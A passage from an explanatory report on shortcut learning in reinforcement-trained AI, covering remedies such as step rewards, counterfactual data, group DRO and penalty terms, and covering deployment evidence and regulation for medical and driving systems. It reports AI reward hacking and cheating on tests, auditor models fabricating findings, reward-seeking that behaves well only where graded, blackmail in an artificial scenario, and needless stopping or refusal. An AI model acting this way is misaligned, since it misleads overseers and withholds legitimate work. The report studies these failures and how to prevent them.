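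Alarming words do not explain the caution either. When the researchers added text to the normal driving videos, the counterfactual models chose to stop or slow down more often with harmless text than with text about hazards. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the rates were 78.8% with harmless text and 72.3% with hazard text.

The same behavior also appeared in ordinary driving on an existing counterfactual dataset. When the human driver had moved sideways by at least half a meter, a model trained without counterfactual reasoning planned a similar move in 18.9% of cases, while a model trained with it did so in 5.6%. Because most of the data shows straight driving, a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. This may explain why earlier work found that counterfactual reasoning improved performance.

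The excess caution was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so reward did not create this shortcut. The two rounds of reinforcement learning, GRPO and GDPO, failed to remove it. This may be partly because both penalized the models for moving far from their starting point, which tends to preserve existing habits. A reward that specifically penalized needless stops might have done better.

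## Changing the training to remove shortcuts

A shortcut usually persists through training because a model that relies on it loses little or no reward. Developers can make the shortcut less rewarding by scoring the steps of an answer as well as its result, training on cases where the shortcut fails, widening the range of tasks, or adding a reward term that targets the shortcut. These remedies differ most in how much developers must know about the shortcut beforehand.

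### Rewarding the steps

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define the two kinds of reward formally. An outcome reward is zero until the last token of the response. A step-level reward gives a score Rₖ at the end of each step k, and training maximizes the average of

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K.

The scores come from a *process reward model*, which can be trained on steps that people have labeled right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), collecting about 800,000 labels. They used the model to choose among many finished solutions to each problem in a sample from the MATH dataset. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not train the solver on these scores, so it could not learn to exploit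 them. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

Estimating the labels automatically is cheaper. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from step 3 but only one of eight from step 4, step 4 probably contains an error. But the score measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If a phrase in the question reveals the answer, most attempts will succeed whatever the step contains, so every step will get a high score and the process reward will fail to penalize the shortcut, just as the outcome reward did.

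Adding up step scores also rewards padding. If each valid step earns 1 point, a solution with two valid steps and one error earns 2, and inserting three true but useless remarks raises that to 5. Averaging the scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the same padding raises the average from 0.67 to 0.83.

Policies exploit step-level scores. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers used a process reward model's score as the only reward, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Another process reward model resisted a direct search for inputs that would fool it, yet a policy trained on its scores still found ways to raise them. According to Pan and colleagues, one reason to expect this is that as the policy changes, its text becomes less and less like the examples the reward model learned from, so the reward model must extrapolate.

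Researchers avoided the exploitation by consulting the process reward model only when every attempt at a question had failed, which is when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. They relied on the answer check the rest of the time, so its errors remain. No step-level score can remove a shortcut that produces valid steps, the case that Chen and colleagues' third theorem excludes by assumption.

In medicine, step labels require expensive experts, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, rewarded a model for reasoning that resembled a reference. They had two models write reference reasoning for six collections of questions about medical images, with DeepSeek-R1 rejecting bad steps. Another model turned each step into a vector, and the added reward was

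exp(−d),

where d is the total distance between matched steps, divided by the number of steps in the reference. A d of 0.5 earns 0.61 and a d of 1 earns 0.37. Average accuracy was 59.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 65.9% after GRPO with a reward for the right answer, and 68.9% when the similarity reward was added, with gains on all six benchmarks.

The design sensibly gives 1 point for a right answer and at most 1 for similarity, so imitating the reference cannot make a wrong answer outscore a right one in the same format. But a statement can resemble the reference and still be wrong. For example, "the heart appears enlarged" and "the heart does not appear enlarged" share most of their words and may have similar vectors. DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, so it could not check whether a reference step described something visible in the picture. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to better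 reasoning, because the similarity term varies among correct answers and so lets GRPO keep learning from groups in which every answer is right. Testing the trained model with blank images would show whether its answers had come to depend more on the pictures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier without labels for individual reasoning steps. It reads a complete line of medical reasoning, searches a medical library as many times as needed, and judges whether the reasoning contains an error. Its reward depended on whether that judgment was right. When the verifier helped to choose among up to 32 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose by 23.5% on the exam benchmark MedQA and by 32.0% on the harder MedXpertQA. These are relative gains over the Qwen model alone, and they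 may come partly from having more attempts. The Qwen model was not trained against the verifier, so its accuracy is little evidence of how reliable the verifier would be as a training reward.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

Developers can instead leave the reward alone and add cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. How many they need depends on the model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small (0.5-billion-parameter) Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts included hints such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When hints were right at least 50% of the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no hints, changing the hint in the test had almost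 no effect.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, a cue had to be right about 80% of the time before the agent started using it. This threshold probably varies between models because a shortcut competes with the model's own ability. A very small model may gain from a hint that is right only half the time, so no single level of correlation is safe for every model.

Soubki and colleagues also derived a formula for how a habit spreads. If s measures the habit in a response and ω is the factor by which an update changes that response's probability, then

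change in the average habit = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's responses follow the hint. If an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance between following the hint and the multiplier is 0.1, so the share following the hint rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Biologists call this relation the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes a trait. It accounts for changes after they happen and does not forecast them, but it makes the aim of the data remedies precise: they work if responses that use the shortcut stop gaining probability on average.

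*Counterfactual examples* are the most direct way to remove a shortcut. For each question with a hint, developers add a copy with a different hint and the same right answer. They must know which feature to change and what the right answer is after the change. The method worked when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of CoinRun levels. It can also overcorrect, as when Xue and colleagues' harmless rewrites reduced needless refusals but made the model comply with more harmful requests.

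A model trained to find hidden misbehavior in other models can do well by always raising an alarm if every model it investigates is misbehaving. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for this task and found that they had to include models with no hidden misbehavior to keep false alarms low. When these models made up half the training cases, Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, on which the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

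*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, changes how much each case counts. Developers sort the training cases into groups g, such as images with and without a metal token, and choose the model's parameters θ to

minimize the largest of the group losses L_g(θ).

Suppose a cue points to the right answer in 90% of cases. A model that relies on it is wrong in 2% of those cases and in 80% of the rest, for an average error of 9.8%. A model that ignores the cue is wrong in 12% of cases in both groups. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower, while group DRO selects the second because its highest error in either group is 12% rather than 80%.

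Sagawa and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks in 2019 and reported gains of 10 to 40 percentage points for the worst-off group on image and language tasks. They also found that its main weakness is memorization. A large network can memorize its training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves nothing to rebalance, so they had to combine the method with stronger regularization. In reward training, the method also has no effect on a question when all eight attempts at it fail, because every advantage is then zero no matter how much weight the question gets.

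Group DRO requires a group label for every case, so someone must suspect a cue before cases can be labeled for it. Performance on familiar cases can also drop sharply. Zech and colleagues tried a simpler form of rebalancing, equalizing pneumonia rates between two hospitals, and their network did better in Indiana but much worse at the original hospitals.

Invariance methods need less specific knowledge, because developers need to know only which environment each case came from. *Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. If a token accompanies pneumonia at one hospital and healthy lungs at another, no single rule that uses the token can be best at both. In a test with colored digits whose colors became misleading, accuracy was 67% with the method and 17% with ordinary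 training. But the method doesn't remove a shortcut that works equally well in all the training environments. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on a range of image benchmarks and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well.

### Widening the range of environments

Developers often cannot identify the shortcut, but they can still train on many kinds of task, in the hope that any given cue will fail in some of them. OpenAI tested this approach for good conduct by using reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations from varied domains, including health, science and education. The training rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The trained models did better than a baseline with the same amount of computation on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks. According to OpenAI's summary, many of the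 situations put the trait under pressure, and a small amount of this data was enough.

Varied training may not remove bad strategies that work in every environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

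Suppose a developer splits 1,000 updates evenly across the training environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 100 updates of practice if there are 10 environments, but only two if there are 500. The habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so all 1,000 updates can strengthen it in either case.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, describes a related toy model in which training continues until learning levels off. Each attempt uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a skill specific to the task. Three quantities determine which spreads: how often each succeeds at the start, how fast each improves, and how far learning in one environment carries over to others. Reward-seeking can take over in a single environment if it begins with an advantage or improves much faster. Adding environments helps it further if it carries over better than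 the specific skills do. In the model, adding environments can offset making reward-seeking rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the number of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills. The essay's model also assumes that getting better at a task does not improve the reward-seeking version of that skill, which the essay calls unrealistic. Readers objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the trained model still needs the specific skill. They also argued that a general strategy need not be bad, since arithmetic also carries over widely.

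The second objection matters most for the choice of remedy. Varied training should also strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the user needs, because doing so is useful in every environment where the reward is accurate. Variety discourages relying on a cue that fails in some environments, but the grader's preference predicts reward in all of them. Wider training could therefore remove ordinary shortcuts while making reward-seeking more common. OpenAI's benchmark results do not settle whether this happens, because a reward-seeker would also behave well wherever it expected good conduct to score well.

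Studies disagree on whether training increases reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that it grew during training of OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such increase. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether variety explains the different results.

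To test the prediction directly, researchers could train several copies of one model, giving each the same number of updates on tasks of similar difficulty and varying only the number of environments. They would then measure the grader gap and each copy's reliance on ordinary cues. If the gap stayed flat as the number of environments increased, that would be evidence against the prediction. *Physics of RL* suggests starting smaller, by training models in which researchers can set the initial advantage of reward-seeking and measure how far it carries over.

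Counting how often a model cheats would not be enough, because a model can seek reward without reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers faking a software test but refrains because a grader would probably notice.

### Adding a term for the shortcut

When developers can detect the shortcut during training, they can charge for it. Soubki and colleagues suggest the general form

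new reward = task reward − λ × (amount of the unwanted habit),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The three targeted rewards described earlier differ mainly in how closely the added term matched the unwanted behavior. The penalties for unnecessary tool calls and for broken rules matched it closely and worked well, though Shen's did much less once an agent had the habit. Zafar and colleagues' bonus for changing an answer when the image changed was less precise, since an answer can change for a bad reason, and it did not make answers more sensitive to the image.

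An added term can also push the policy from one bias to another, as the length penalty did, or teach it to avoid detection. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by not penalizing cheating. When a monitor detects a cheat, their method confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can prevent cheats, including kinds the monitor never detected, while still letting the model learn the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

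Another approach uses the model's internal activity during training. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers identified a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts and gave less credit to attempts that showed it strongly. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from cheating in 99.9% of attempts to 24.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. When researchers instead suppressed the pattern only after training, while the model was answering, it still cheated in 72.3% of attempts.

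Changing the form of the reward can also help. Rosu and Wang first scored each of their auditor's investigations on its own. They tried two versions of this reward, and the auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit.

### Which remedy fits which source

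| Source of the shortcut | Most suitable remedy | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|
| A cue that matches the right answer in training | Cases where the cue fails | The cue, or environments in which it varies |
| A reward that ignores how the model did the task | A penalty, or checks on the steps | How to recognize a violation or a bad step |
| A checker that accepts wrong answers | Repairs to the checker | Which wrong answers it accepts |
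| Examples the model imitated | Better examples or a different teacher | Where the habit came from |
| The grader's own preferences | None established | How the model acts when the grader is wrong |

A habit learned in pretraining may need any of the first three remedies, depending on whether reward training would otherwise leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

Deleting bad examples has had mixed success in removing habits that models learn by imitation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained six models on another model's work, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reward training, and removing the examples that had not solved the task prevented this. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, had less success with habits that Google's Gemini had learned by imitation, including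 confusion about the date and blackmail in an artificial scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses eliminated these two habits, while deleting the prompts did not. The habits they studied seem to spread through examples that show no obvious sign of them, whereas tests can detect cheating on a programming task.

The resources needed to repair a checker vary widely. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, having a small language model review only the answers a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and increased the time per training step by 6%. A hybrid checker that applied a rule first and then a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. An automated process repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks with loopholes for $3.60. Replacing a flawed checker with a trusted one some of the time is more demanding. In one experiment,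 the trusted checker had to be used on every second step to prevent collapse, and the policy still produced the phrase that had fooled the flawed one.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies had tested a defense against exploitable checker errors during reinforcement learning. The clearest published example at the largest scale comes from Anthropic, which has used the varied, explanatory training data from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

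## What evidence a deployment in medicine or vehicles needs

No training method can yet guarantee a model free of shortcuts, so hospitals and transport authorities have to judge how much harm the remaining ones could do. Suppose a system errs on 1% of familiar cases and 40% of cases where conditions have shifted, and 5% of the cases it meets in use are shifted. Its actual error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%,

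about three times what a test on familiar cases showed. The shifted cases cause two-thirds of the errors. Perfecting the system on familiar cases would still leave an error rate of 2%, while halving its errors on shifted cases would lower the total to 1.95%.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

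A clean trial record limits the error rate only for cases like those in the trials. If the 3,000 cases are a random sample of real use, about 150 of them are shifted, and a clean record on those shows only that the error rate on shifted cases is below 2%. If all 3,000 come from the developer's own data, they may include no shifted cases, and then they put no limit on that rate. Trials at a single hospital or road junction also share many conditions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

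Showing that disasters are rare enough can require an impractical number of operating hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the main EU rules for driverless vehicles, suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years, and a major software update during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier hours. Approval therefore has to rest partly on other kinds of evidence.

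### Safeguards before and during use

The first safeguard is testing at other sites. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning system from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The system's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals already had the system. The study does not establish why it did so poorly, and nothing suggests that training on reward was involved. A hospital could have discovered the problem by testing it this way before relying on the alerts.

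Counterfactual tests can come next. They change one irrelevant cue in an existing case and check whether the answer changes, so they need few new patients or roads. If the answer stays the same across 3,000 pairs of original and altered cases, changing that cue probably alters the answer in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The result covers only that cue, whereas testing at a new site can expose cues that nobody suspected.

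The system can then run silently, receiving live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. This is a fair test of a diagnostic model, because its answer would not have changed the scan, but a much weaker test of a controller. For a driving planner, running silently amounts to open-loop evaluation, with the weaknesses described earlier. Running a sepsis policy silently shows how often it disagrees with doctors, but not what its doses would have done to the patients.

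Developers can restrict a deployed system to certain conditions, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines this domain and the vehicle must recognize the domain's limits, including those set by rain, fog, light, lane markings and type of road. A hospital could similarly restrict a model to certain scanners and age groups. Such limits help when staff or sensors can observe the shift.

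For other shifts, a detector can look for inputs unlike the training data. Suppose that in the opening example it flags 80% of shifted cases and 5% of familiar ones. People then have to handle 8.75% of all cases, and the error rate on the rest falls from 2.95% to 1.43%. But real detectors can fail unexpectedly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

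A detector may also miss a shortcut failure because nothing in the case looks unusual. For example, a network that has learned to identify collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them can miss one in an untreated patient. That patient's X-ray has no tube, like most X-rays in the training data. Only the combination of a collapsed lung and no tube is unfamiliar, and a detector that does not pick up the collapse will not flag the case.

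When its confidence is low, a system can also *abstain* and leave the case to a person. In the study of an autonomous primary-care system by Sivanathan and colleagues, described earlier, the confidence threshold removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true diagnosis. But a model that relies on a shortcut may be confident when it is wrong, so a threshold will catch fewer of those errors.

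A system that abstains needs a safe fallback. In a clinic, that is a doctor with time to take the case. In the EU, a driverless car must perform a *minimal-risk maneuver*, which means stopping in the safest possible place. It should normally brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 meters. The car may move on only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Stopping too readily is also dangerous, so the approval tests also check that the car does not keep blocking traffic.

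The last safeguard is monitoring after release. In 1,000 random cases, auditors should find about 10 errors at the advertised rate of 1% and about 30 at the true rate of 2.95%, a clear difference. The audit has to include cases that staff accepted without complaint, because counting only the times a doctor overruled the system would miss any error the doctor also believed.

Monitoring has to continue because a system changes the setting it works in. A *safety case* is a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use and environment. If doctors adapt their practice to the system's advice, assumptions in the original safety case may no longer hold, so Habli and colleagues want developers to keep updating it.

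### Why human review misses these errors

Many deployments rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. A reviewer can catch a dose with a misplaced decimal point, but may miss an error that comes from a shortcut, because the answer can be fluent, specific and plausible. Suppose a reviewer in the opening example catches 80% of errors on familiar cases but only 20% on shifted ones. Total error falls from 2.95% to 1.79%, a 39% reduction, whereas a trial on familiar cases alone would show an 80% reduction.

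The information needed to spot the mistake may also be missing. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a representative case in which a woman tells a triage system that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the system does not ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and routine follow-up. A doctor who reviewed only the conversation might find that advice reasonable.

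Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how wrong advice affects experts. They had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten mammograms with correct advice, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong advice. The table shows the percentage they classified correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
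|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong far more often than advice from a good product would be, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene when an automated car makes a mistake. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car failed to respond to an obstacle ahead, and 21 of the drivers crashed into it even though they were looking at it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders to pay attention had kept their eyes on the road, but many apparently expected the car to act.

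People do not always follow bad advice. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians chose better treatments than the system recommended, partly by adjusting its suggestions. But in the Kenyan clinics, clinicians often followed harmful advice. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, this advice most often involved unsuitable drugs (46.2%) and missing diagnoses (31.6%).

Habli and colleagues conclude that when a clinician makes the final decision, nobody can establish the software's safety in isolation, because the system includes the clinician. A trial should therefore test the person and the software together, on cases where the software is wrong.

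### Rules for medical AI

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled medical devices that pose more than a low risk. In August 2025, it finalized guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make the updates it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Retraining can introduce a shortcut, and a plan that tests each update only on the original hospital's data could miss it.

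In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance covering a device's whole life, from design to monitoring (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026, and the FDA has put the final version on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). A reviewer can ask for a counterfactual test, but because guidance is not binding, neither document can oblige every manufacturer to run one.

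The EU's AI Act (2024) will set binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires them to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers must also state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires developers' data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, and Article 14 requires a design that helps human overseers stay aware that they may trust the system too much.

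These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency triage of patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A shortcut that fails at an ordinary new hospital would be hard to reconcile with Article 15. But the article sets a goal without prescribing a test, so compliance will depend largely on technical standards and on how assessors interpret "appropriate". A manufacturer could claim to comply by reporting high accuracy on held-out data and showing that its software tolerates corrupted files, without testing how the model responds when a suspect cue is changed.

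### Rules for automated vehicles

The AI Act's robustness duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. Under the 2022 EU regulation, a manufacturer must show that its system is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The per-scenario requirement resembles a limit on worst-group error, because good performance on empty straight roads cannot make up for poor performance at junctions.

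The regulation also makes it harder to fit a system to the test. The approval authority chooses combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle position, and it may add scenarios. Officials must conduct or witness tests on a track and on real roads, because simulation alone is not enough. A planner that merely repeats its last action would probably fail these closed-loop tests. Officials also simulate faults in individual components, much as researchers falsified planners' speed readings in the experiments described earlier.

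Some of the tests are close to counterfactual pairs. The car must handle pedestrian crossings with and without pedestrians. It must avoid a stationary person in its lane but must not brake hard for a manhole cover. The first comparison could reveal a planner that had learned to slow down at every crossing.

These pairs change something that should affect the car's behavior. A test for a shortcut would also change something that should not affect it, such as the background behind a pedestrian, while keeping the danger the same. The authority may choose such a test, but the regulation does not require it to look for misleading cues. Manufacturers must describe how each input affects the car's behavior. For a network that turns camera images into a driving path, the whole image could count as one input, so the description might reveal little about which parts of the image matter.

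UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring and the safety case, which is the manufacturer's own argument that the vehicle is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. An assessor could question a safety case that ignored shortcuts, but only if the assessor knew to ask about them.

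Neither text is yet a worldwide requirement. One is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. In a notice of July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which each participating country must bring into its own law, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The UN framework also excludes driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it does not cover cars whose safety depends on an attentive driver.

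China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave. NHTSA plans to seek comments on objective, practicable and repeatable tests of driving skills. Repeatable tests are fairer to manufacturers, but developers can train for the exact scenarios if these are public and never vary. An NHTSA outline from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes possible chapters on safety cases and advanced validation methods.

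The US government has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Without a pedal, an occupant cannot brake directly when the system misjudges a situation, so the system's automatic fallback becomes more important.

None of these medical or vehicle rules explicitly requires a test designed to catch a shortcut. The EU vehicle regulation comes closest because an independent authority chooses the test conditions.

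### How strict to be

Delaying a new system that is better than current practice also causes avoidable deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) simulated many possible futures for automated cars. In nearly all of them, allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. The distance was too short to show an effect on deaths, because the US has roughly one traffic death per 80 million miles driven. The result also applies only to the kinds of streets where the cars drove.

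The case for strict evidence requirements is that a shortcut can cause thousands of copies of one policy to make the same mistake on the same day, for example after a scanner upgrade or a change in road markings. Human doctors and drivers make more varied mistakes. Kalra and Groves's comparison also assumes that the cars' safety is known, but a shortcut can make that estimate wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a serious hidden shortcut is. Suppose 1,000 people a year die under current practice, and a new system would cut that to 800 if it works as tested but raise it to 1,500 if it has such a shortcut. Releasing the system immediately saves lives on average if the probability of the shortcut is below 200/700, or about 29%. A high score on familiar cases does little to settle whether that probability is 5% or 50%, but tests at other sites and counterfactual tests can settle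 it.

Regulators can therefore insist on varied tests without demanding an enormous number of them. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 trials under familiar conditions would add cost and delay but reveal almost nothing about how the system performs when conditions change. A few hundred trials at each of several unfamiliar sites could reveal a 40% error rate almost immediately.

They can also limit the number of people exposed while evidence accumulates. The EU has limited exemptions for driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit first for automated valet parking, where cars travel at no more than 30 km/h. In return, the system must avoid every collision with anything in or crossing its path, and testers place the smallest person it must detect in up to eight positions, including behind curves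 and at both ends of ramps. At low speeds, stopping is usually a safe response to an unfamiliar situation, so an undiscovered shortcut is less likely to kill someone than on a motorway.
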